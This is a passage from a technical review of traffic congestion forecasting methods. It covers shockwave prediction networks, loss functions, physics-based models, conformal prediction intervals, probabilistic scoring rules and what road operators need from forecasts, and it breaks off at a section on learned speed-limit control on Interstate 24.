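Khajeh Hosseini and Talebpour (2023), in *Towards Predicting Traffic Shockwave Formation and Propagation*, assumed that every vehicle reports its position ten times a second. They turned the time-space diagram of each lane into a grid with cells of 3 metres by 0.1 seconds. Each cell is 1 if it contains a vehicle and 0 otherwise. They then blurred the grid slightly to make the pattern easier to learn. Their network uses the last 20 seconds of traffic on 610 metres of road to predict the grid for the next 20 seconds. Its design comes from a network for restoring damaged images.

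Real trajectory data were too scarce for training, so Khajeh Hosseini and Talebpour simulated more than 2,000 runs on a three-lane highway. In each run, randomly chosen vehicles braked suddenly or drove slowly for several minutes. These disturbances always began in the 20 seconds of data the network received, not in the 20 seconds it had to forecast, because, they state, the network can't foresee a single driver's random braking. It forecasts how a wave develops once its trigger is in the data.

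Khajeh Hosseini and Talebpour then tested the network on real trajectories from California without retraining it. The mean absolute error in density was 16.6 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 13.4 in the simulation. They measured density in blocks about 30 metres long, so one vehicle in a block counts as 33 vehicles per kilometre. The error is about half a vehicle per block, which seems quite good. But they did not compare the network with a simpler forecast. A wave at 15 km/h moves only 83 metres in 20 seconds, so shifting the current pattern upstream by that distance might do almost as well.

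Twenty seconds of warning could help an automated car brake gently, but it is too short for most of what a control room does. Even perfect data on every vehicle's position and speed would reveal a disturbance only after it had begun. Since a slight slowdown can grow into a clear one within two minutes, such data would give little warning of a jam that starts this way.

### Giving large errors more weight

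An operator can change what a network learns without buying any new data, by changing the loss. The focal loss gives extra weight to large errors, on the assumption that they mark the rare and difficult cases. For an absolute error e, it is

loss = σ(β × e)^γ × e, with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The constants β and γ control how strongly the weight depends on the error. Xie and Mallick (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Loss Functions*, set β to 0.2 and γ to 1. If e is in mph, the weight is 0.5 for an error near zero, 0.73 for an error of 5 mph and 0.98 for one of 20 mph. A large error therefore counts at most twice as much per mph as a small one.

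The focal loss does little to stop a network from missing jams, because it penalises a missed jam and a false alarm of the same size equally. Suppose traffic will run at either 56 mph or 12 mph. Under plain absolute error, the best forecast is 56 mph until the probability of a jam passes one half. Under the focal loss, it stays at 56 mph until the probability passes one third. It then falls slightly, to about 53 mph at a probability of 45 percent, a difference that a driver or an operator would not notice.

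Xie and Mallick compared this loss with several others on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. To measure performance in congestion, they chose sensors whose speeds have two clear peaks, used an algorithm to find abrupt changes in speed, and scored the forecasts within two readings of each change. The table shows Graph WaveNet's errors, in mph, for forecasts an hour ahead on METR-LA.

| Training loss | MAE, all traffic | RMSE, all traffic | MAE near changes | RMSE near changes |
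|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 3.53 | 7.37 | 9.14 | 14.62 |
| Focal loss on absolute error | 3.60 | 7.22 | 8.82 | 13.93 |
| Squared error | 3.85 | 7.07 | 8.73 | 13.10 |
| Gumbel loss | 3.85 | 7.03 | 8.71 | 13.06 |
| Balanced squared error | 4.19 | 7.14 | 8.67 | 12.70 |

The Gumbel loss is squared error with less weight on small errors. With the settings in this test, the two losses are nearly identical for errors above 2 mph and, as expected, gave nearly identical results. Balanced squared error corrects for some speeds being rarer than others in the training data. It had the lowest errors near changes, with an MAE 5 percent below that of plain absolute error, but its MAE over all traffic was 19 percent higher.

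Choosing a better network helped more than changing the loss. D²STGNN, a newer graph network, had an MAE of 8.52 mph near changes and 3.35 mph overall when trained on plain absolute error. Both figures are lower than Graph WaveNet's with any of the losses. On PEMS-BAY, which has less congestion, the focal loss slightly increased the hour-ahead MAE near changes for both networks.

Xie and Mallick recommend the focal loss for a low MAE and the Gumbel loss for a low mean squared error. Their results support this as an easy adjustment, but they don't show that either loss solves the problem of missed jams. With every loss in the table, the worst 1 percent of Graph WaveNet's hour-ahead forecasts on METR-LA were wrong by more than 30 mph.

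### What extra weight does to false alarms

The focal loss treats both kinds of mistake alike, but a loss can give extra weight to errors in slow traffic, much as CASAformer's does. If errors during jams count R times as much as other errors, the forecast that minimizes weighted absolute error predicts congestion when the probability of a jam exceeds 1/(1 + R).

Xie and Mallick do not count false alarms, so a hypothetical example illustrates the effect. Suppose a model's inputs justify the following jam probabilities across 1,000 forecasts: 2 percent in 800 cases, 15 percent in 120, 40 percent in 50 and 90 percent in 30. About 81 jams would occur.

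| Weight on errors in jams | Probability at which the forecast switches | Jams forecast | Jams missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27 | 54 | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 47 | 34 | 33 |
| 9 | 10% | 65 | 16 | 135 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 catches 20 more jams and adds 30 false alarms. Raising it from 3 to 9 catches another 18 jams but adds 102 false alarms. The extra weight makes the model forecast jams more readily without giving it new information about which mornings will be bad. It also fixes the balance between missed jams and false alarms during training. If the model gave the operator a probability, the operator could choose the threshold later, and could use a lower one for a harmless warning sign than for closing a ramp.

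The loss in *MMCAformer* does almost the opposite. It models errors with a Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional very large errors, so it penalises them less than squared error does. For example, with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 5 mph, an error of 40 mph adds 3.7 times as much to the loss as an error of 10 mph, instead of 16 times. The network still did well in slow traffic, but the study doesn't compare this loss with a congestion-weighted one, so it is unclear how much the loss contributed.

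### Traffic physics as a penalty

Traffic physics could help where data are scarce, because vehicles are conserved even in jams the network has not trained on. However, many studies of methods that use it test how well they reconstruct past traffic. Reconstruction, like adaptive smoothing, can use readings from after the moment being estimated. A forecast can't, so a method that reconstructs traffic well may still be of little use for forecasting.

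A physics-informed neural network takes a place x and a time t as input and outputs the speed u there. Training penalises two things: differences from the detector readings, and violations of a traffic equation at thousands of points where there are no readings. Ka, Leclercq and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Adaptive Domain Decomposition Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Traffic State Estimation*, use the LWR equation with a parabolic fundamental diagram, in which speed falls in a straight line as density rises. In terms of speed, the equation is

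∂u/∂t + (2u − v₀) × ∂u/∂x = 0

where v₀ is the speed on an empty road. The penalty is the square of the left-hand side, which is zero when the equation holds.

This penalty causes trouble at a congestion front. In the LWR model, speed jumps at the front, so its slope there is infinite and the equation has no meaning at that point. A smooth network can only draw a steep ramp. Suppose the ramp covers a drop in speed of Δ over a distance δ and moves at the correct speed. Adding up the squared violation across the ramp gives

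Δ⁴ / (3δ)

Halving the width of the ramp doubles the penalty, so training can reduce the penalty by blurring a front that is actually sharp. Networks also tend to learn smooth patterns before sharp ones, which adds to the blur.

Ka and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the road. They first train one network on the whole stretch and find where it violates the equation most. They then divide the road at a place where the violations are small and train a separate network for each part. Speed may jump at the boundary, but a further penalty discourages predictions in which vehicles appear or disappear there. This penalty uses the same relation between flow, density and front speed as the formula for w.

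They tested the method on five mornings of data from the Nashville cameras, estimating speeds along about 4 miles from the speeds at only 3 to 7 points. The average RMSE was 5.60 mph, compared with 6.10 mph for a single physics-informed network and 5.81 mph for an older method with four fixed parts. With three points, about a mile apart, the error was 6.45 mph, compared with 7.22 mph for the single network. With seven points, the older method did better than the new one.

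The penalty helped much more than splitting the road. The error relative to the actual speeds was 34.7 percent for a network without physics, 17.7 percent for a single network with the penalty and 16.3 percent for the split network. But the network without physics is a weak baseline, because it has only coordinates and a few detector readings as input and almost nothing to constrain its estimates between detectors. Ka and colleagues did not compare their method, which trains for about 500 seconds per reconstruction, with adaptive smoothing, which does the same task in about a second.

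The parabolic diagram also makes waves travel too fast in congestion. In the equation, small disturbances travel at 2u − v₀. If v₀ is 70 mph and traffic moves at 10 mph, they move upstream at 50 mph, about four times the wave speed that the cameras near Nashville recorded. The equation's small weight, 0.05 compared with 0.85 for the detector readings, probably limits the error. But a forecast would have no later readings to correct it, and the waves would quickly end up in the wrong place. Ka and colleagues mention a triangular diagram as a standard alternative, which would suit stop-and-go waves better.

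### Traffic physics as a counting rule

Another way to use the conservation of vehicles is to build it into the calculation. Lichtlé, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *(U)NFV*, divide the road into short cells and let a network estimate only the flow F across each boundary between cells. The density in cell i then follows from counting:

kᵢ(t + Δt) = kᵢ(t) + (Δt / Δx) × (F into cell i − F out of cell i)

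where Δx is the length of a cell and Δt is the time step. Suppose a cell is 64 metres long and has 40 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. In ten seconds, five vehicles per lane enter and four leave. The extra vehicle raises the density by 1/0.064, or about 16 vehicles per kilometre, to 56.

Finite volume methods divide a road into cells and calculate the flow of vehicles between them. Engineers have long used a formula for this flow. Lichtlé and colleagues replace the formula with a neural network that can also use information from more distant cells and earlier time steps. Vehicles that leave one cell enter the next, so the network can't create or lose vehicles inside the road, even if its flow estimates are wrong. The method also doesn't need slopes, so a sharp front doesn't cause an infinite penalty.

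The network was trained on one hour of density data from the Nashville cameras and then run for nearly four hours of that morning and for seven other days. On the other days, its relative error in density averaged 36 percent, compared with 63 percent for the best classical method. The network has fewer than 3,000 parameters, and an hour of data would be far too little for most networks in this field. Building in the physics therefore helps when data are scarce.

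Part of the advantage over the classical method probably comes from using data from more distant cells. With cells 64 metres long and time steps of 10 seconds, a rule that uses only adjacent cells can carry information at no more than 6.4 metres per second, or 23 km/h. That is fast enough for stop-and-go waves, but vehicles in free flow cover nearly 300 metres in 10 seconds. The largest network uses five cells on each side of a boundary, which raises the limit to 115 km/h. Lichtlé and colleagues found that it followed free-flowing traffic much better, and that this helped it predict when waves would end. A classical method with shorter time steps would be a fairer comparison.

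The four-hour run is also not a four-hour forecast, because both the network and the classical method receive the measured density at each end of the road at every step. A wave entering from downstream therefore appears in the data as soon as it arrives, and the model only has to predict how it crosses the 4-mile stretch, which takes the wave about 20 minutes. Vehicles entering from upstream cross the stretch in about 4 minutes when traffic flows freely. The test shows that the network can realistically simulate traffic between two measured points. To forecast further ahead, an operator would first have to predict the density at both ends.

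### Wrong inputs in a physical model

Predicting those ends is difficult, and physics does not remove the resulting error. In the first worked example of a congestion front, 1,800 vehicles an hour arrived and the end of the queue moved back at 15 km/h. With 5 percent more traffic, it would move back at about 17.7 km/h, and after half an hour a forecast based on the lower flow would misplace the end of the queue by 1.3 km.

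An error in a parameter can matter just as much, even when the model's equations are correct. If 1,900 vehicles an hour arrive at a bottleneck and 1,800 get through, the queue grows by 50 vehicles in half an hour. If the capacity drop is larger that day and only 1,710 get through, the queue grows by 95, almost twice as many.

Some physical models make such errors grow along the road. METANET is a widely used simulation model that, unlike LWR, can produce stop-and-go waves, because drivers in it take time to adjust their speed. It divides the road into segments of length L and updates the speed v of each one as follows:

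new v = v + (T/τ) × [V(k) − v] + (T/L) × v × (v₋ − v) − (ηT/τL) × (k₊ − k) / (k + κ)

T is the time step and τ is the time drivers take to adjust. The first bracket moves the speed towards V(k), the preferred speed at density k. The next term accounts for vehicles arriving from upstream, where the speed is v₋. The last term slows traffic if the density ahead, k₊, is higher, and η and κ control how strongly. An engineer has to fit these constants and the three that define V(k) to data from the road.

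Hickert, Raghavan and Wu (2026), in *On the Input Sensitivity of METANET Models*, calculated how a small error in the traffic entering a road changes from one segment to the next. They assumed a density of 35 vehicles per kilometre, just above the level at which congestion begins in the model. A slowly varying error grew by up to 58.5 percent in each segment with one realistic set of parameters, but faded away with another.

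At that rate, an error grows tenfold over five segments. If each segment is 400 metres long, as in Hickert and colleagues' experiments, an error of 1 vehicle per kilometre at the entrance grows to 10 after 2 km. The calculation holds only for small errors near that density, so it can't give the error's final size. Some sensitivity is probably unavoidable, since a model that lets small disturbances grow into waves will also let some input errors grow.

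As a remedy, Hickert and colleagues re-estimate the parameters every ten seconds instead of fitting them once. They prove that when input errors are small, this lowers the upper limit on how much the fit to measured traffic can deteriorate. In a simulated example, the advantage disappeared when the errors became large. The calculated limit was also lower with changing parameters for an hour of stop-and-go traffic near Nashville, but it is not a measured forecast error.

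Parameters that change over time also help less with forecasting than with describing traffic that cameras have already recorded. The method chooses new parameters by comparing the model with measured traffic. A forecaster has no measurements for the next half hour and would have to keep the latest parameters or predict how they will change. Drivers may behave quite differently once a jam forms, so the latest parameters could be wrong at the onset of congestion, when the forecast matters most.

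## Can a model tell when its own forecast is unreliable?

A forecast that often fails at the onset of congestion can still be useful if it comes with a good estimate of its uncertainty. That estimate is usually a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual speed with a stated probability. For example, a model might forecast 70 km/h with a 90 percent interval from 45 to 90 km/h.

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a model's prediction intervals. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, its 90 percent intervals contain the actual speed 90 percent of the time, and jams follow 30 percent of the warnings that give a 30 percent probability. Good intervals are also narrow, since an interval from 0 to 200 km/h always contains the actual speed but is useless as a forecast.

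The interval score for a 90 percent interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the actual speed falls outside it. Lower scores are better. An interval from 45 to 90 km/h scores 45 if the actual speed is 60 km/h, and 45 + 20 × 15 = 345 if it is 30 km/h.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges a full forecast distribution. It is the earlier threshold-weighted score without the limit at 50 km/h, so F is again the forecast distribution and y the actual speed:

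CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, over all speeds z

*Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) gives an equivalent form for models that generate random samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent samples from the forecast, and E is the average. When the forecast is a single speed, the samples are identical and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

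Take again a road with a 40 percent chance of 20 km/h and a 60 percent chance of 90 km/h.

| Forecast | Average CRPS (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 28.0 |
| Normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation | 20.5 |
| 40% chance of 20 km/h, 60% chance of 90 km/h | 16.8 |

The normal curve's 90 percent interval (6 to 118 km/h) contains every outcome, but its 50 percent interval (39 to 85 km/h) contains none. A distribution can therefore have good coverage at one level and still have the wrong shape.

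### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction adds intervals to any forecasting model without assuming a shape for its errors. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the record.
2. Run it on other data, the calibration set, and note the size of each error.
3. Sort the n errors. For a 90 percent interval, pick the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new forecast for the upper end of the interval, and subtract it for the lower end.

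With 99 calibration errors, the analyst picks the 90th smallest. If that is 8 km/h, a forecast of 90 km/h gets an interval from 82 to 98 km/h. If this forecast's error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when added to the other 99, it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

That argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A sudden jam breaks this assumption. Suppose the 99 calibration errors come from free-flowing traffic, and then an unforeseen jam produces twelve errors of about 70 km/h in one hour. If every order were equally likely, the twelve largest of the 111 errors would almost never be the last twelve, but in traffic this happens easily because large errors come one after another.

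Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) point out a further problem for sensor networks in *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series*. Even if the errors at each sensor are exchangeable, the errors of the whole network may not be, because the sensors influence each other.

Adaptive conformal inference tries to correct for such changes during use. It adjusts the permitted share of misses, α, after every observation:

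new α = α + γ × (0.10 − miss), where miss is 1 if the speed fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise

With a step size γ of 0.01, six misses in a row lower α from 0.10 to 0.046. The interval is then based on the 95.4th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th. If most past errors come from free flow, that percentile is still a small error, and the jam is already half an hour old. For a forecast an hour ahead, the method also can't detect a miss until an hour after the model made the forecast.

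Adaptive inference works better for slow changes. *OmniST* (2026) tested 90 percent intervals on data from Delhi that drifted with the seasons. Late in the test, the fixed intervals contained only 50 percent of the actual values. Adaptive inference raised this to 91 percent, but its intervals were 46 percent wider on average over the whole test.

### How overall coverage hides failure in jams

Even when its assumption holds, ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all traffic. Suppose 95 percent of cases are free flow, with 94 percent coverage, and 5 percent are congested, with 20 percent coverage. Overall coverage is

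0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 20% = 90.3%

The intervals meet their 90 percent target while missing four out of five congested readings.

Even correct intervals can have low coverage in jams. If the inputs justify only a 4 percent risk of a jam, a correct 90 percent interval can leave out the jam speeds, since it may miss up to 5 percent of outcomes at each end. It will then miss every jam that does occur. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and the remedy is again to group the cases by what was known when the model made the forecast.

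An analyst can also group forecasts and calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. One group might contain all forecasts made while a downstream sensor shows a queue. *pintervals* (2026) notes that each group needs enough calibration data. A group with fewer than nine calibration cases can't produce a finite 90 percent interval. The paper also notes that no conformal method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual set of inputs.

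The groups may even depend on the outcome, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The method then tests every possible speed against past cases that ended in the same group. If the model forecasts 90 km/h, a speed of 20 km/h would mean an error of 70 km/h. The method keeps 20 km/h as a possibility if errors that large were common among past jams. The result can be two separate ranges, one for a jam and one for free flow. If the model misses most jams, however, the jam range will appear in nearly every forecast and be of little use as a warning.

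### Interval tests from 2022

In *Deep-Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting*, Mallick, Balaprakash and Macfarlane (2022) trained 25 versions of DCRNN to forecast quantiles of speed on METR-LA. A quantile is the speed that traffic will stay below with a given probability. Training for the 5 percent quantile penalises each mph of error 19 times as heavily when the actual speed is below the forecast as when it is above. Quantiles suit congestion well because the 5 percent quantile should drop to jam speed as soon as the risk of a jam passes 5 percent.

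Their 95 percent intervals were 8.3 mph wide on average at 15 minutes and 12.3 mph at one hour. They report the interval score but not coverage. The score at one hour was 29.3, so if exactly 5 percent of speeds fell outside the intervals, those speeds were outside by 8.5 mph on average.

The networks' disagreement was of some use as a warning of unreliable forecasts. It was larger at sensors with more variable speeds, and it rose when speed dropped or recovered in the examples that Mallick and colleagues plotted. They recommend forecasting only 15 minutes ahead at the 11 most variable of the 207 sensors, and 30 minutes ahead at another 42.

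Disagreement among repeated forecasts is far too small to serve as a prediction interval on its own. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Traffic Forecasting*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 95 percent intervals for traffic flow on the PEMS datasets. On three of these datasets, intervals from repeated forecasts with random parts of the network switched off covered 34 to 54 percent of observations, and those from a quickly trained ensemble covered 31 to 43 percent. Both reflect only epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model. Their full method also estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and rescales that estimate on held-out data. Its intervals covered about 95 percent.

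Qian and colleagues take this result as support for their assumption that flow is normally distributed. The support is weak, because a distribution with the wrong shape can still have good coverage at one level.

### Newer intervals, sorted by traffic state

Guo and colleagues compared conformal methods on a graph network's forecasts, most of them five minutes ahead. The table shows the results for 90 percent intervals on METR-LA.

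| Method | Coverage (%) | Width (mph) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 89.5 | 9.5 | 16.8 |
| SeqCP, which uses only the latest errors | 85.5 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| NexCP, which gives older errors less weight | 89.3 | 9.3 | 16.1 |
| CoRel, which uses relations between sensors | 90.3 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| SCALE, the team's own method | 89.1 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

SCALE separates errors that many sensors share from local ones and calibrates the local errors given the shared ones. This lowers the score by 15 percent compared with the ordinary method. But ordinary conformal prediction already comes within a percentage point of its target on average, even though traffic violates its assumption, probably because the calibration and test periods contain similar shares of congestion when each spans several weeks. These averages do not show how reliable either method is during a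 jam.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, measured coverage separately for each traffic state. They tested three foundation models that had been trained on large collections of time series, with no further training on the roads tested. Each test used 30 of the 50 most frequently congested sensors in METR-LA or PEMS-BAY. Wang and colleagues counted a forecast period as free flow if speed stayed above 55 mph, as congested if it stayed below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise.

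Coverage of the 90 percent intervals was near the target in free flow, moderately lower in congestion, and worst in transitions. The table shows the percentage coverage in transitions for forecasts an hour ahead.

| Dataset and model | Original | With adaptive inference | With historical speeds | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, Chronos-T5 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| METR-LA, Chronos-Bolt | 68.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
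| METR-LA, Moirai | 80.3 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-T5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-Bolt | 54.9 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| PEMS-BAY, Moirai | 71.6 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 74.9 |

Adaptive inference helped little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shape of the forecast distributions. Traffic was about to be either fast or slow, but the models predicted a single peak between the two. An interval wide enough to include both speeds also includes all the speeds between them, which seldom last.

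One remedy replaces some of a model's 100 samples with speeds that the same sensor recorded in the past after a reading that matched the current one. This added the missing peak and raised coverage by 3 to 16 percentage points, but made the intervals 50 to 80 percent wider.

Wang and colleagues defined transitions by what happened later, so even a perfect forecaster might cover less than 90 percent of them. Sampling directly from each sensor's past speeds, without a forecasting model, covered about 82 percent. The gap between 55 and 82 percent is therefore better evidence of a fault in the model than the gap between 55 and 90. The models also received readings from only one sensor at a time, so a graph network that also uses downstream readings could do considerably better.

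City traffic shows a similar pattern. In *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control*, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) used decision trees and conformal intervals to forecast how many vehicles would enter part of Xuancheng, China. Their 90 percent intervals covered 90.7 percent of all cases but only 75.7 percent of cases where demand turned out to be high. This comparison also selects cases by their outcome and covers only seven test days.

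### Models that generate possible futures

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a possible future remains, here an hour of traffic at every sensor. Different starting noise gives a different future. In *CoReFlow*, Chi, Zhang and Ma (2026) compared three diffusion models with their own model, which produces a future in a single step. The table shows their results for flow on PEMS07, in vehicles per five minutes. The last column follows from the sample formula for the CRPS.

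| Model | Mean absolute error of one sample | CRPS | Average difference between two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSTG | 39.0 | 21.3 | 35 |
| USTD | 26.6 | 19.2 | 15 |
| SpecSTG | 35.6 | 18.5 | 34 |
| CoReFlow | 18.8 | 18.2 | 1 |

In a calibrated forecast, two samples differ from each other about as much as each differs from the actual traffic. DiffSTG and SpecSTG come close. CoReFlow has the best CRPS, but its samples differ from each other by only about one vehicle and from the actual flow by 19. They are accurate as point forecasts but give almost no information about uncertainty. A model that gives no uncertainty estimate can also have a competitive CRPS. STAEformer outputs a single value, so its CRPS equals its mean absolute error of 19.4, which is better than DiffSTG's CRPS.

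Chi and colleagues argue that a model's forecast distribution doesn't need several peaks because traffic at a given hour and weekday varies little. This may hold for flow, but the distribution of speed can have two peaks where that of flow has one. They acknowledge that their method works best when the forecast distribution is close to single-peaked.

### Why separate intervals cannot describe a wave

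Suppose a 5 km road is divided into ten 500-metre stretches. For each stretch, a model forecasts a 20 percent chance that traffic will be moving at 15 km/h in half an hour and an 80 percent chance that it will be moving at 60 km/h. These ten forecasts fit at least three very different situations.

| Situation | Slow stretches at one moment | Time to drive 5 km at those speeds |
|---|---|---|
| One wave, always two stretches long, in one of five places | 2 | 8 min |
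| Each stretch slows independently | usually 1 to 3 | usually 6.5 to 9.5 min |
| The whole road is slow or none of it is | 0 or 10 | 5 min (80% chance) or 20 min (20% chance) |

In all three situations, the average travel time is 8 minutes and every sensor has the same distribution, interval and expected CRPS. Only the first contains a stop-and-go wave of known length. To describe that wave, a forecast has to show which low speeds occur together.

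Moghadas, Rodrigo Bonet and colleagues (2026), in *Teger*, found that forecast errors at neighbouring sensors in Brussels stayed correlated for about 40 minutes. They modelled these correlations and scored the forecast total over all sensors using CRPS, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts. For forecasts an hour ahead, including the correlations between sensors lowered the CRPS by 4 to 13 percent, depending on the dataset. But their model uses normal distributions, so it can't represent a road that will be either free or jammed.

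A set of scenarios can represent both the shape of a stop-and-go wave and the uncertainty about when it will arrive. Each scenario is one complete time-space diagram of the future. A set might contain a hundred of them, with waves of realistic depth and length that arrive at different minutes. The model then doesn't have to choose between a flat forecast and a wave at a single, probably wrong, time. Averaging the scenarios into one speed per place and minute would produce the flat forecast again.

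Scenarios can also come from a physical model. *Stochastic Shockwave Dynamics in First-Order Traffic Flow* (2026) generates many density patterns for a simulated road and calculates a travel time from each. The travel times averaged 9.3 minutes, and 5 percent exceeded 13.6 minutes.

### Scoring whole scenarios

The energy score extends the CRPS to forecasts covering many places and times. It replaces the absolute difference between two speeds with the distance between two whole scenarios (the square root of the summed squared differences). In principle, the score favors forecasts with the correct joint distribution, but *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) warns that the score may barely distinguish forecasts that differ only in which values occur together.

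The variogram score targets exactly that. In its simplest form, it compares the actual speed difference between two places, a and b, with the average difference in the scenarios:

VS = Σ (|y(a) − y(b)| − E|X(a) − X(b)|)², summed over all pairs

In the example above, two stretches that the wave always fills together have an actual speed difference of zero. The wave scenarios also give zero, while independent slowdowns give an average difference of 14.4 km/h and a penalty of 207. However, *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) explains that adding the same amount to every speed doesn't change the score, so an analyst should report it together with the CRPS. Both multivariate scores also have versions that give more weight to chosen outcomes, such as low speeds.

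A simpler method is to define an event and calculate the share of scenarios in which it happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between that share and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Long and colleagues used it to isolate the benefit of forecasting demand jointly across roads and minutes. They generated 100 scenarios of demand at seven entry roads over 15 minutes, using past errors to reproduce which roads and minutes tended to have high demand together. For comparison, they shuffled the same values independently, which removed these links but left the separate distributions unchanged. The joint scenarios had a Brier score 8.8 percent lower for unusually high total demand and 3.6 percent lower for high demand that persisted.

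For stop-and-go traffic, the event could be a wave at least 300 metres long crossing a given point between 8:20 and 8:30. The Nashville trajectories are detailed enough to check such forecasts, but the five-minute flows on which Chi and colleagues compared their generative models are too coarse.

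## What should be shown before a road operator relies on a forecast?

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on what the operator uses it for. A three-minute delay in a queue warning is more serious than a three-minute error in an estimated arrival time, because the warning may come after a crash, while the wrong arrival time only annoys a driver.

### What each use needs

A queue warning alerts drivers to slow traffic just ahead. Ramp metering uses traffic lights on an on-ramp to limit how many vehicles join the motorway. The figures below are rough estimates from typical motorway speeds and distances, and no authority prescribes them.

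| Use | How far ahead | Tolerable timing error | Cost of a missed jam | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival times | up to an hour or more | about 5 min | drivers arrive late | drivers leave too early |
| Route advice | 10–60 min | 5–10 min | drivers join the queue | needless detours, crowded side roads |
| Queue warnings | 0–2 min | under 1 min | rear-end crashes | drivers stop believing the signs |
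| Variable speed limits | 0–2 min to warn, 5–20 min to dissolve a wave | about 1 min | crashes, or a wave that keeps going | needless delay, lower compliance |
| Ramp metering | 5–15 min | 2–5 min | a breakdown and the capacity drop | queues on ramps and city streets |

Arrival time forecasts are the least affected by errors in a wave's predicted location, because a trip's travel time is the sum of the times over many stretches of road. A driver who crosses a 5 km road with one short wave on it loses about three minutes wherever the wave is.

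Queue warnings require the exact position of the end of the queue but hardly any forecast. Near Nashville, the sign gantries are about half a mile apart. A driver at 60 mph covers that distance in 30 seconds, and a wave moving upstream at 12.5 mph covers it in 2.4 minutes. If the operator's data are two minutes old, the end of the queue has already moved about 0.4 miles upstream, which is most of the distance between gantries.

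Ramp metering has to start at the right time because ramps are short. A ramp with room for 40 cars fills up in ten minutes if the lights hold back 240 cars an hour. An operator who starts ten minutes too early has no space left on the ramp when metering is first needed.

The operator should act when the probability of a jam is above C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting prevents if a jam occurs. For example, a detour that adds 8 minutes but avoids a 20-minute delay is worthwhile when the probability of a jam is above 40 percent. A warning sign costs little and may prevent a serious crash, so a much lower probability justifies it.

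### Why most alarms are wrong

Onset is rare, so even a fairly good alarm is usually wrong. Take 10,000 five-minute intervals at one location, about 35 days, with onset in 1 percent of them. The alarm catches 80 percent of the onsets and also goes off in 5 percent of the other intervals:

- correct alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 80 of the 575 alarms (14 percent) are correct. The control room would get about 17 alarms a day, and two or three would be correct.

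Half of the alarms would be right if the alarm went off in only 0.8 percent of the quiet intervals. Switching the alarm on only when onset is more likely also helps. If onset occurs in 5 percent of rush-hour intervals and the other rates stay the same, 46 percent of rush-hour alarms are right.

An alarm that is right 14 percent of the time can still be useful if acting on it costs less than 14 percent of the loss it prevents. But that cost may rise, because drivers who have seen many false warnings may ignore the next one.

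"False alarm rate" also has two meanings. It can be the share of quiet intervals that trigger an alarm, which is 5 percent in this example, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 86 percent. An operator comparing two products needs to know which meaning each supplier uses.

### Arrival times in Google Maps

Map services already rely on learned forecasts for arrival times. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that was then running worldwide. The system divides common routes into stretches of about 20 short road segments. For each stretch, it forecasts the driving time for departures now and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. For a long trip, it uses the forecast for when the driver will reach each stretch.

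The table shows the RMSE in seconds for Los Angeles. The trip figures come from one week of live use in January 2021.

| Forecast | One stretch, now | One stretch, an hour ahead | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current speeds | 47.6 | 79.3 | 154.2 |
| Historical average | 53.4 | 60.2 | 171.3 |
| Network without the road graph | 40.7 | 50.1 | 139.0 |
| Graph network | 40.3 | 49.9 | 138.1 |

Both networks clearly beat the simple forecasts, but using the road graph improved the trip forecast by less than a second. The comparison favours the networks a little, because they could fall back on simpler models where data were missing and the two simple forecasts could not. In Sydney, the share of trips with an error above a set threshold was more than 40 percent lower than with Google's previous system.

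These results are good evidence that the network can predict arrival times. They don't show whether it can locate the end of a queue, because the errors were measured over whole stretches of road and whole trips. The results are also from 2021, and Google may have changed the system since. *DuETA* (2022) describes a similar service at Baidu Maps, with a model designed around how congestion spreads.

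### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The road near Nashville with the camera system also has a learned controller for variable speed limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that it has set the limits on 67 gantries along 17 miles since March 2024. They trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards.

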